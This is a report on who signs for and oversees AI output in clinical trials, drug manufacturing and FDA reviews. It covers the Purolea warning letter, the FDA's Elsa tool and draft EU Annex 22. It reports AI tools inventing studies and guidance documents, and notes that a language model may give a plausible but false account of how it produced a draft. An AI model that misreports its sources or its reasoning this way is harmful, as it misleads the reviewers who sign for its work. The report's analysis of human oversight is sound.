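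When a model proposes participants, the investigator's signature on an enrolment still means that the participant meets the criteria. It doesn't cover whether the model works, which the investigator usually can't judge. E6(R3) deals with this by requiring the sponsor and the investigator to document who is responsible for each computer system used in the trial, and the responsible party has to keep the system validated. If the sponsor supplied the screening model, the sponsor should have approved it. If the hospital bought the model for its own use, the duty may fall on the investigator's side, which may have no technical team.

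The sponsor's physician has a less well-defined role. In its application to start a trial, a sponsor must name the person who monitors the trial's progress and the people who evaluate safety information. Part 312 does not require any of these people to be a physician, but under E6(R3) the sponsor should have medical staff available to advise on the trial. The clearest medical signature is on the report written at the end of the trial. Under ICH E3, the standard for these reports, an investigator or the sponsor's responsible medical officer signs to confirm that, to the best of their knowledge, the report accurately describes the trial's conduct and results.

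That statement covers every sentence, whoever or whatever drafted it. The officer can ask a human medical writer why the report plays down four cases of raised liver enzymes. A language model asked the same question may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it wrote the draft, so the officer, or someone the officer trusts, has to compare the text with the data tables. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" is a reasonable limit because nobody can check everything, but someone who checked nothing can also use it as an excuse.

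ICH E9, a 1998 standard, makes a qualified and experienced statistician responsible for a trial's statistical work. The sponsor must settle the analysis plan before anyone learns who received which treatment, and must record when each happened. The dated plan makes it hard to pick the most favourable analysis afterwards. If an AI model chooses how to handle missing data, the plan should state that choice and the model's version. Otherwise, the dated plan offers much less protection than it appears to.

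Statisticians also use AI to write analysis code. Companies often check important results by having two programmers write the code separately and comparing the numbers. If both programmers use the same language model, their code may make the same mistake in handling participants who dropped out, and the numbers will match. The statistician who approves the results should therefore know how each programmer wrote the code.

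The safety officer, who is often a physician, judges whether the drug may have caused an adverse event. Under Part 312, the sponsor must report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction to the FDA within 15 calendar days of determining that it qualifies. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the limit is seven days from when the sponsor first received the information. That limit still applies if a model misclassifies a death as non-serious. If a model misclassifies another serious reaction, the 15-day period does not start until someone determines that the reaction qualifies, but the sponsor must still review safety information promptly. Once the drug is on sale in the European Union, the company must also have a named person responsible for its safety monitoring.

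Finally, a company official signs the application to sell the drug. On the FDA's application form, this official certifies that the data have been reviewed and are, to the best of their knowledge, true and accurate. A wilfully false statement is a crime. The official may be five or six steps away from any AI output and relies on the signatures of everyone in between.

### Signatures in the factory

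US rules on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) require a drug manufacturer to have a quality unit. Under 21 CFR 211.22(a), the unit has legal authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. Under paragraph (c), it approves or rejects every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Another section requires it to review and approve a batch's records before the company releases the batch.

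The rules are stricter for the master production record, the recipe from which workers make each batch. One person must prepare, date and sign it, and a second must independently check and sign it. A company that uses AI to draft the recipe still needs both people. If the first person only pastes the AI's draft into a template, the second is the only one who has examined it.

For certain operations that would otherwise need two people, such as weighing ingredients and calculating yields, the manufacturing rules let automated equipment replace the person who does the work, while one person verifies that the equipment did it properly. These operations do not include writing the master record. That exclusion is sensible because a new drug has no known correct recipe to check the record against, whereas a person can check a scale against a known weight.

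The European Union makes an individual responsible for releasing each batch of a drug. Directive 2001/83/EC requires a manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person with the education and experience it prescribes. This person certifies in a register that each batch meets the law and the terms of the drug's authorisation. The EU's clinical trial regulation has a similar requirement for drugs still in trials.

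A Qualified Person approves a decision that rests on many outputs. Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing guide acknowledges that Qualified Persons have to rely on the company's quality system, and says they should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. If an AI camera system has inspected a batch of 80,000 vials, the Qualified Person would want to know that the company validated the version in use, that nobody has changed the lighting or the glass supplier since, and that the system still rejects test vials with known defects. They would not look at every image. The July 2025 draft of Annex 22, on AI in manufacturing, would bar generative AI, such as language models, from critical uses.

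### The Purolea case

In October 2025 the FDA spent three days inspecting a factory in Livonia, Michigan, where Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), warning letter 320-26-58 of 2 April, sets out the findings. The firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

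The firm was allowed to use AI for this, but it violated 211.22(c) by not reviewing the documents for accuracy and compliance with the rules. The FDA also found that the firm had sold drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product to specification. The firm replied that it had not known about this requirement because, in the letter's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

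Process validation is a basic requirement, and the firm's reply shows why reading AI documents carefully may not be enough. A reader can notice a wrong number on the page, but will notice that a whole procedure is missing only if they already know it should be there.

The other violations would have been serious without any AI:

- The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and an open dock door exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors.
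- The firm released products without testing them for harmful microbes.
- It did not adequately test its ingredients, including some at high risk of a contaminant linked to fatal poisonings.
- Its quality unit failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.
- It sold products for shingles and genital herpes as drugs without FDA approval.

The AI agent did not cause the insect problem, and it is unclear whether it caused the testing failures, because the FDA does not describe what the AI-written procedures contained. Batches could have gone untested because the procedures were bad or because staff did not follow good ones.

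Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter, but some of its unexpired products were still on the market. The FDA wrote that if the company resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

### How far the Purolea letter reaches

The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting CGMP duties. The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

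The FDA applied an existing rule that would also have covered procedures written by an incompetent consultant. Kalie Richardson, an attorney interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought the problem was that nobody at the firm knew enough about manufacturing rules to recognise when the AI was wrong. Richardson did not think the agency objected to drafting documents with AI.

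In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a blog post for an industry association, Hubmayr attributes the failure to automation bias: reviewers examined the documents less closely because they looked complete and professional. That is a real danger elsewhere, but it doesn't fit this case very well, because the FDA describes a firm that did not review the documents and did not know the law. Training staff to be more sceptical of AI would not have taught them that the law requires process validation.

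DLA Piper's reading of the letter, that a company violates the manufacturing rules unless a person reviews and approves every AI output, seems too broad. The letter concerns procedures and specifications, which a quality unit has always had to approve one by one. In the FDA's own example of Drug B, nobody approves each of the camera system's readings. A company that applied the sentence about "any output" to such a system would have to stop using it or pay people to sign thousands of readings a day. The quality unit does need to approve each AI-written procedure, but for the camera system it makes more sense to approve the model, sample its results and approve the batch.

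The FDA's letter to one firm shows how the agency reads 211.22(c) when nobody has reviewed AI-written documents. It does not show how the agency would treat a company whose competent quality unit reviewed a document and missed an error, which is likely more common in large companies. Warning letters are also informal and advisory, and no court has tested the FDA's reasoning in this case. Nor does the letter show how many other manufacturers leave AI-written documents unreviewed.

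In the letter, the FDA repeats that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, who is responsible for quality regardless of the contract's terms. A company that hires others to make its drugs could therefore be responsible for procedures that a contractor's AI wrote without the company's knowledge. Hubmayr recommends that contracts state what the contractor may use AI for, how people oversee that use, and what the customer can audit.

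DLA Piper advises companies to give clear instructions on how, when and where staff record their review. Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted by NutraIngredients, suggests a harder test, which is whether staff can defend what a quality document requires and why. For example, an inspector could ask the person who signed a specification why the limit for an impurity is 0.2% and not 0.5%, and someone who had only clicked "approve" would struggle to answer.

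### How the FDA uses AI in its own reviews

The regulator signs last. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA must refuse a drug if the company has not shown that it is safe, or if there is no substantial evidence that it works. An official signs the approval letter, which is based on reviews by the agency's physicians, statisticians, chemists and others. Under 21 CFR 10.70, the FDA must keep a file documenting the basis for each significant decision, and the author of each document in the file must date and sign that document. A reviewer who copies an AI summary into a review therefore signs for the summary too.

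The FDA launched its AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. At first, staff had to give it documents themselves. The agency then merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform, HALO, and in May 2026 began connecting it to Elsa 4.0 so that staff can query the data directly. Staff can also use Elsa to build custom agents, generate documents and analyse numbers. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, gives the example of a reviewer assessing an implant, who previously had to search several systems for earlier submissions, trial evidence and adverse event reports.

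Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy who now works for the research company Parexel, told PharmaVoice that the Office of New Drugs could use Elsa to summarise a drug's regulatory history, which can span years. Fakhouri does not believe the agency uses it for final decisions. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews* reports an FDA spokesperson's statement that the agency's AI agents make no regulatory decisions and that staff review and validate all AI outputs before using them in an official action.

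But a summary can influence a decision without making it. If Elsa summarizes nine years of correspondence and leaves out a 2019 letter in which the FDA questioned the drug's effect on the heart, the reviewer may never ask about the heart. The reviewer would still have made the final decision, and every sentence in the summary might be correct.

Turow reports that the FDA also uses AI to pick out low-risk factories for one-day inspections, in a pilot programme announced in May 2026. The agency would need to give some of those factories a full inspection to learn how often the model is wrong. AI seems to play little part in the inspections themselves. Steven Musser, an FDA food official quoted in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought it would be difficult for an inspector to use AI information during an inspection.

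### Errors and the human check

Staff reported errors from the beginning. In June 2025, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful while others had received wrong answers. In July, three employees told CNN that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One of them said that anything they didn't have time to double-check was unreliable.

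In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, an FDA reviewer said they had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies that cite FDA guidance, because it made up guidance documents. One invented quotation was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for the document.

The colleagues' search was a fairly easy human check because it only had to establish whether a document existed. It is harder to check whether a summary gives a real study the right weight. The health department told NOTUS that language models inherently hallucinate and that the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training. Futurism reported that Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, conceded to CNN that Elsa could hallucinate and said that staff did not have to use it.

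These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous employees and concern the first version. Athni reports that the agency has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. Language models have also improved a great deal since then. Fakhouri also described a system that retrieves passages from a defined database and restricts the model to them. This should make invented documents rarer, but the system may still retrieve the wrong passages. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that the FDA still does not disclose enough about how it uses AI, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the errors have stopped.

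In its announcement of Elsa 4.0, the FDA says that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this is hard to believe for a tool that searches 40 merged data sources. To verify that Elsa had found every relevant document, a reviewer would have to repeat the search by hand, and the tool would save no time. In practice, reviewers probably check the passages that Elsa cites and trust it for the rest. If so, the agency would do better to say this and to test regularly how much Elsa leaves out.

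Checking also takes staff. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, and Athni warns that sudden cuts like these could leave too few people to validate Elsa's output. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 openings in November 2026. Athni also worries that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence will gradually lose the ability to spot errors in it. This loss would be hard to measure because the same reviewers would be expected to notice it.

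### After the leadership changes of 2026

Most of the people who introduced these tools have left the FDA. Commissioner Marty Makary, who promoted Elsa, resigned in 2026. Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, also left. In July, Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who governed AI across the agency and that each division might go back to running its own projects. She expected no change in the FDA's policy on how drug companies use AI.

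The government filled part of the gap on 8 September by again putting someone in charge of AI at the FDA. Jared Seehafer became the first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, and his job is to set strategy and priorities for the whole agency, according to *Jared Seehafer Named FDA Deputy Commissioner for Tech & AI* (Edwards, 2026). He had been an adviser at the agency since August 2025 and earlier co-founded a company that makes compliance software. *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the acting heads of the centres that review drugs and biological products became permanent the same day.

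The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee in November, and on 30 November the health secretary announced that Sara Brenner would replace Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

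The law firm Skadden notes in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) that policies announced in press releases and on social media are easier to reverse than those adopted through formal procedures. The FDA's assurances that people check Elsa's work came in a press release and a spokesperson's email, so a new commissioner could drop or weaken them without consulting anyone. But a regulation requires reviewers to sign and date their reviews, and the agency would normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments before changing it.

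## How do technical teams and clinical decision-makers divide the work?

A signature means little unless people with the right knowledge did the work behind it. Regulators want technical teams and decision-makers to share that work, but they have written much less about which group decides what. The most detailed text so far is a European draft on drug manufacturing. Companies have published little about how they divide the work themselves.

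### What the EMA and the FDA agreed on

EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten principles, each a sentence or two long, that the EMA and the FDA issued jointly in January 2026. Principle 5 calls for expertise in both the AI technology and its context of use throughout the technology's life cycle. A sponsor that consults a kidney specialist only at the first planning meeting does not meet this principle, because the specialist is also needed when a hospital laboratory changes its units two years later. Under principle 8, the sponsor assesses the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. The FDA's draft guidance recommends a similar assessment when a person is in the loop.

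The principles don't specify who counts as an expert, who sets the acceptable error rate, who approves the model or who can stop it. Principle 9 recommends scheduled monitoring but doesn't assign it to anyone. The two agencies describe the principles as a foundation for later good practice. It would be unreasonable to expect the principles to assign specific roles, because a biotech company with 12 employees can't divide the work the way a company with 80,000 does.

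A company could follow principle 5 and still leave important decisions unmade. Suppose an engineer tells a monthly meeting that the model misses 2% of serious cases. The physician assumes that the engineer considers 2% acceptable, and the engineer assumes that the physician would object if it weren't. The minutes show that both attended, but neither has decided whether 2% is acceptable.

The regulators hope to complete more specific guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027, but in June 2026 they were still working out its scope, according to meeting notes (EMA, 2026). At a meeting in February, they had already warned drug companies not to expect very detailed rules, because many issues depend on context and because sponsors and applicants are ultimately responsible for following the rules (EMA, 2026, February meeting notes).

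### Who does what under draft Annex 22

European regulators have been more explicit about manufacturing. An EMA working group drafted *Annex 22* with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates that extends well beyond Europe. The draft covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

Section 2.1 of the draft calls for "close cooperation" between process experts, quality staff, data scientists, IT staff and consultants, from the choice of algorithm through to daily operation. Each also needs defined responsibilities. The process expert knows the production step that the model will assist, such as filling vials. In a clinical trial the nearest equivalent would be a physician, so the draft is only an indirect guide to how sponsors should divide the work.

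The process expert has the most clearly defined role. Under section 3.1, the expert is responsible for an adequate description of the model's intended use, including common and rare variations in its input. Data scientists can build the model and run the tests, but section 4.2 makes the expert responsible for the acceptance criteria, which are the results the model must achieve in testing. The description and the criteria must both be approved before the acceptance tests begin.

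Suppose a company tests a model for finding cracked vials on 90 vials with large cracks and 10 with hairline cracks. Human inspectors find 80 of the large cracks and 7 of the hairline ones, or 87 in all. The model finds 88 and 2, or 90 in all. A data scientist who looks at the total would report an improvement, but a process expert might well reject the model because it misses 8 of the 10 hairline cracks, which can let bacteria into a sterile drug. Under Section 4.2, the expert can set different criteria for different subgroups.

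Section 4.3 adds that the criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the company has to know how well its staff perform now. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion article, argues that most organisations have never measured this. IFPMA, the international drug industry federation, also sees a need to measure human performance, but for a different reason. In *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), it worries that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people because regulators are less familiar with the tools.

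The test also has to include enough cracked vials. If inspectors find 87 out of 100, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%, so a model that finds 90 may be no better. The company has to run this test before it moves the inspectors to other work.

Section 6.5 limits cooperation. Staff who have had access to the test data should not help train the same model, because they might adjust it, perhaps unintentionally, to handle those particular cases well, and the test would no longer show how it handles new ones. Where a company is too small to keep people apart, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who has not.

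This affects process experts and physicians as much as data scientists. Somebody has to label the test data, for example by deciding which vials are cracked or which patients had a drug reaction, and that person then knows the test cases. A sponsor with only one kidney specialist can't easily have that person both label the test records and advise the engineers during training, so it needs a second specialist or the paired arrangement.

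ISPE (2025), a society of engineers and other professionals in drug manufacturing, accepts that test data should be independent, but wants the annex to include less detail on how companies achieve this. It objects to detailed instructions throughout the draft, and suggests deleting the sentence that makes a process expert responsible for the acceptance criteria. It also asks the drafters to clarify who counts as a subject matter expert. That clarification is a good idea, since a company could otherwise give the title to whoever is available. Deleting the sentence about acceptance criteria would be a mistake, because it is one of the few places where a regulator has specified who makes a particular decision.

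The draft is less explicit about who does what once the model is running. Under sections 10.3 and 10.4, the company regularly monitors the model's performance and checks whether its inputs still resemble those it was designed for. An input check could have revealed the change in creatinine units in the trial-screening example. But the draft doesn't specify who does the monitoring or who can switch the model off, so companies have to settle this under their existing quality rules.

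### Less testing of the model means more work for people

Sections 3.3 and 10.5 of the draft apply when a model provides input to a person's decision (a "human in the loop") and the company has tested the model less because a person makes the decision. Under section 3.3, the company describes the operator's responsibility as part of the intended use, and monitors the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Under section 10.5, it keeps records of the reviews, and an operator may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had.

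An error does harm only if the model makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the more thoroughly a company tests the model, the less it may have to rely on the reviewer. Suppose a company can tolerate one wrong result in 1,000. If it tests the model on 3,000 representative cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, which meets the target even if the reviewer catches nothing. If it tests only 30 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could be almost 10%. At that rate, the reviewer would have to catch about 99 of every 100 errors to meet the same target.

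Showing that a reviewer is this good also takes a lot of testing. The company would have to insert about 300 known errors into the reviewer's work, and the reviewer would have to catch all of them. This moves the testing from the model to a person, whose performance may vary from day to day and who may leave for another job.

Drapeau makes a similar argument and suggests testing the person and the model together. He compares this to how factories test sterile filling. Staff run the line with a nutrient broth in place of the drug, performing all the usual steps, and then check whether anything grows in the vials. The test covers failures caused by either the room or someone's technique. For AI, he would qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess when any of the three changes. The test should include known kinds of failure, such as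 an invented reference, and realistic time pressure.

This would be a sensible way to put principle 8 into practice, but it could be expensive. A company with 40 reviewers whose supplier makes an important change every month would have to reassess 480 combinations a year, and would probably do better to accept fewer updates.

Reviewing every output can also fail for reasons unrelated to effort. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company that built a tool to classify deviations, which are departures from approved manufacturing procedures, by risk. The company's quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable.

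When Bhandari and the company compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk. The tool had been trained on a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a deviation didn't contain words from the training, such as "sterile", the tool rated it low or medium, and some of these deviations should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

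The technical team could have known which site the training data came from, and the quality team knew what went wrong in packaging. Someone who knew both facts might have predicted the problem before the tool reached the second site. Bhandari's account is a single case from a consultant who sells compliance advice, and it doesn't show how common such errors are, but it gives some support to ISPE's objection to section 10.5. ISPE would prefer automated monitoring that alerts an expert to anomalies, so that people review outputs only when necessary. In Bhandari's case, a chart of risk ratings by site would have been more useful than another signature on each rating. But automated monitoring finds only the patterns that someone thought to look for, and would probably miss a single badly misjudged deviation at a site with normal averages. A company that uses it should still have people check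 a random sample of outputs.

### The dispute over generative AI

These controls are meant for models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft would not allow critical manufacturing uses of other models, including those that continue to learn and generative AI such as large language models. Companies could still use generative AI for non-critical work if qualified staff were responsible for checking that its outputs were suitable.

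A model that always gives the same answer isn't necessarily safer. The trial-screening model that misread creatinine would have made the same mistake every time. Repeatability mainly helps people test a model and reconstruct what went wrong. Drapeau points out that drug makers also have long experience of controlling things that vary, including laboratory tests on living cells.

He gives better reasons for caution. A manufacturer that uses somebody else's language model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't show that the data excluded its test cases. The model's explanations may not describe how it arrived at an answer, and its confidence in a word does not measure whether a statement is true. The supplier may also change the model without the manufacturer knowing. Each of these problems makes one of the draft's controls difficult to apply.

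The industry mainly objects that the drafters exclude a type of technology rather than a level of risk. ISPE asks them to allow advanced models in critical uses when a company can justify it, and argues that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude. It also complains that the draft doesn't define "direct impact". Suppose a language model drafts a master production record, and a quality specialist corrects and signs it. The record determines how workers make every batch, but the specialist checks it before they use it. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether this use is critical, and it is close to what went wrong at Purolea. IFPMA calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive, and points out that EU annexes are regulation and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S. But it accepts that human oversight tends to weaken as people come to trust a system,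 so it wants companies to train reviewers and make responsibility for oversight part of their role.

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. Regulators had finished reviewing them by April 2026, according to the conference report *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026). Many respondents opposed a categorical ban on technologies such as language models. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters were considering whether to focus more on a model's impact and how companies could reduce the risks, and less on whether its output varies (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

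The EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event includes the question of how much human oversight a company still needs if it has guardrails, meaning technical controls that block or flag bad outputs. It also includes the harder question of whether any critical decisions would be unsafe to give to AI under any combination of guardrails and oversight. The agency invited academics and other regulators, but EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists people from industry associations as leads on all six topics. They know how factories work, but their associations' members want to use the technology and so have a stake in the answer.

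Drapeau infers from the workshop that the regulators are reconsidering the ban. This seems likely, but the EMA has said only that it is still considering the results of the consultation. In February it expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. By June it planned to publish in early 2027, according to the *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting of its data steering group. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, when Bhandari's article appeared. Manufacturers therefore have to plan for 2027 using a draft whose most disputed clause may change.

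### Handover, joint team or review board

One way to divide the work is a handover, in which the technical team builds and tests the model, writes instructions and passes it to the people who will use it. This is cheap and makes it easy to keep the testers separate from the builders. Most companies also get the software they buy this way. But the instructions contain only what the technical team thought was worth writing down. For example, an engineer may not mention that all the training data came from a sterile factory, because nobody has yet suggested using the tool anywhere else.

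In a joint team, people from both groups work on the model from the first question until the company retires it. Principle 5 and section 2.1 of the draft annex both point towards this arrangement. An engineer who sees creatinine values jump can ask the kidney specialist about it the same day. But the specialist's time is scarce. If a company runs 30 models and each needs two hours of a physician's time a week, that adds up to one and a half full-time physicians. A physician who has spent two years on a model may want it to succeed, so they shouldn't be the only person to approve it. There is little direct evidence on whether joint teams make better decisions.

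A central review board reviews models from across the company and decides which ones staff may use. It can apply the same standard everywhere, and its members are less attached to any one project. But a board that meets once a month can delay urgent changes. It also relies on documents instead of observing the model in use, so it can more easily confirm that a monitoring plan exists than notice that nobody is following it.

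Niazi (2025), in *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments*, recommends a governance structure with members from quality assurance, data science, IT and regulatory affairs to oversee how the company rates the risk of models, tests them and monitors them. The list doesn't include anyone who knows the production process or the patient, which is a serious omission if its members are to judge whether an error rate is acceptable. Niazi also reports that some drug companies have created separate "AI Quality" departments, but does not name them. For AI projects at GSK, Pfizer, Novartis and other companies, the review describes what the technology does and how much time or output the companies say they gained, but not who approved the models or could stop them.

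AstraZeneca is the best-documented exception. Mökander and Floridi's *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit of its AI, which assessed whether the company's conduct was consistent with a set of moral principles. The researchers found that the main difficulties were ordinary problems of running a large organisation and had little to do with the technology. The company had to apply the same standards in departments that were used to making their own decisions, settle which systems the audit covered, and get staff to change how they worked. It also struggled to measure whether any of this had an effect.

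*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) is an inside account, since three of its five authors worked at AstraZeneca. It recommends that other companies build on the policies and structures they already have. AstraZeneca combined local and central elements, with an internal service that advised project teams and a central AI Resolution Board. This seems reasonable for a decentralised company, because a board that tried to review everything would soon have a long queue. But neither study can show that AstraZeneca's models made fewer errors as a result. An audit against principles checks the company's conduct, and a team can follow every procedure and still build a model that misses sick patients.

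According to press reports, Sanofi gives its drug development committee an AI recommendation on whether a drug should move to the next stage. The committee's members are unusually senior for humans in the loop, and they make the decision that the model is meant to inform rather than overseeing the model as a review board would. The recommendation could help executives who have backed a drug for years and may find it hard to give up. It could also influence all the members at once, especially if they hear it before forming a view. The company could guard against this by having each member record a vote first. It would also need someone outside the committee to compare past recommendations with how the drugs later performed. That comparison would be slow, since a drug can take years to fail, and incomplete, since nobody finds out whether a drug that the committee dropped would have worked.

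A large company will probably need a joint team to build and monitor each important model, and somebody outside the team to approve it. For a tool that only helps staff find old documents, a handover with good instructions may be enough.

### Models from outside suppliers

The work is harder to divide when the technical team belongs to another company. Under section 2.2 of draft Annex 22, a manufacturer must have the documents on a model's training and testing available and review them, even if a supplier did the work. If the supplier refuses to share them, for instance to protect its methods, the manufacturer would have to find another supplier or keep the model out of critical uses.

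Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation to run all or part of a clinical trial. Under 21 CFR 312.52, a sponsor can transfer its legal obligations to such a firm only in writing, and it keeps any obligation that the document doesn't cover. If the firm uses AI to sort safety reports and the contract doesn't assign the checking of the results, the sponsor should assume that it is still responsible for that checking.

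Several companies may be involved. Suppose that a sponsor hires a research firm, the firm licenses screening software, and the software sends patients' records to a language model run by a fourth company. The fourth company's engineers then update the model without knowing about the trial, and the sponsor's physician, who knows which errors would be dangerous, never hears about the update. Drapeau warns that a company can't control changes that it can't see. The EMA's workshop questions covered the same problem, including how manufacturers can still audit suppliers independently when the AI runs in the cloud.

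Contracts can solve part of this. A sponsor could require notice before any change to the model, the right to stay on the old version until the trial ends, access to test results, and the name of an engineer its physicians can call. The research firm would have to get the same terms from its own suppliers. The sponsor could also run the same 200 test records through the system every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. This would show a large change within a day, even if nobody announced it. A change that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably go unnoticed, so the sponsor would still need to retest the model properly after every update it learned about.

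### A possible division of work for Drug A

The table below illustrates one possible full division of roles for the FDA's example of Drug A, in which a model identifies which trial participants can go home after dosing. This division combines ideas from the principles and draft Annex 22, and no regulator has prescribed it.

| Task | Who decides | Who contributes | What this means for Drug A |
|---|---|---|---|
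| Define the question | The sponsor's trial physician | Technical team, investigators | Which participants can safely go home after dosing, and for whom nobody should use the model |
| Set the acceptable error rate | The sponsor's trial physician | A statistician, the safety physician | The highest tolerable share of reactions among participants sent home |
| Test the model | A statistician who did not help to build it | Physicians who label the test records and take no part in training | Results for the model alone, for physicians alone and for both together |
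| Approve its use | A senior medical officer from outside the project | Quality staff, who confirm that the test followed the plan | A dated sign-off for one version of the model in one trial |
| Monitor it | The technical lead for data and risk labels, the safety physician for reactions | Investigators, who report doubtful labels | A joint review every week, and an immediate call after any reaction at home |
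| Stop it | Any investigator at their own site; the safety physician or the technical lead for the whole trial | Nobody else needs to agree | Every participant stays for 24 hours until the senior medical officer approves a restart |

Only one person decides in each of the first four rows, because when people share a decision, it can easily happen that nobody makes it. The contributors matter just as much, especially for the error rate. Suppose the trial physician wants no more than one in 1,000 of the participants sent home to have the reaction. To show this with 95% confidence, the statistician would need about 3,000 test records of people labelled low risk, with no reactions among them. If the earlier trials provide only 600 such records, then even with no reactions in any of them, the statistician could show only that the rate is probably below one in 200.

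The physician then has to choose. The sponsor could accept the weaker assurance, keep everyone in hospital until it has more data, or send people home with a wearable monitor. It could also have the technical team make the model more cautious, so that it labels fewer people low risk. The statistician can't make this choice because it depends on how much risk is acceptable in order to let people spend the night at home. But without the statistician, the physician might have written "one in 1,000" into the protocol and believed that the test had confirmed it.

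Under the arrangement in the table, stopping the model is easier than restarting it. A needless stop keeps participants in hospital an extra night and costs the sponsor some money, but a late stop could lead to a death. The technical lead can also stop the model, because the first sign of trouble may be unusual data that appears hours before anyone falls ill.

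## How is AI overseen inside a clinical trial?

Drug A is hypothetical, but AI already does comparable work in real trials. It can score biopsies, search hospital records for eligible patients, and collect results while a trial is still running. A person signs off on each of these tasks, and their review is more reliable if they can examine what the model examined. A pathologist can look at the biopsy, and a trial coordinator can open the patient's record, but the committee that monitors a trial for harm mostly sees tables prepared by other people or software.

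### Scoring a liver biopsy

AIM-NASH is a tool from the company PathAI that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. Sponsors can use it in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH), a severe fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified AIM-NASH, making it the first AI drug development tool to qualify. Qualification means that the regulator accepts a tool for a stated context of use, so each new sponsor doesn't have to justify its use in full again.

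Pathologists score four features of a liver biopsy. Fat and inflammation each get 0 to 3 points, and ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, gets 0 to 2. The sum of these three is the activity score, which ranges from 0 to 8. Scarring, or fibrosis, is scored separately from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis. Some of the definitions leave a lot to judgement. A biopsy with a "few" ballooned cells gets 1 point and one with "many" gets 2, and experts disagree about which cells are ballooned.

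A single point can change whether a patient qualifies for a trial or counts as a treatment success. To enter, patients commonly need an activity score of at least 4, with at least 1 point for each feature. Two common measures of success are an improvement of at least one stage in fibrosis and "resolution", which requires a ballooning score of 0 and an inflammation score of 0 or 1. So two pathologists who disagree about whether a biopsy contains a few ballooned cells can also disagree about whether the patient's treatment succeeded.

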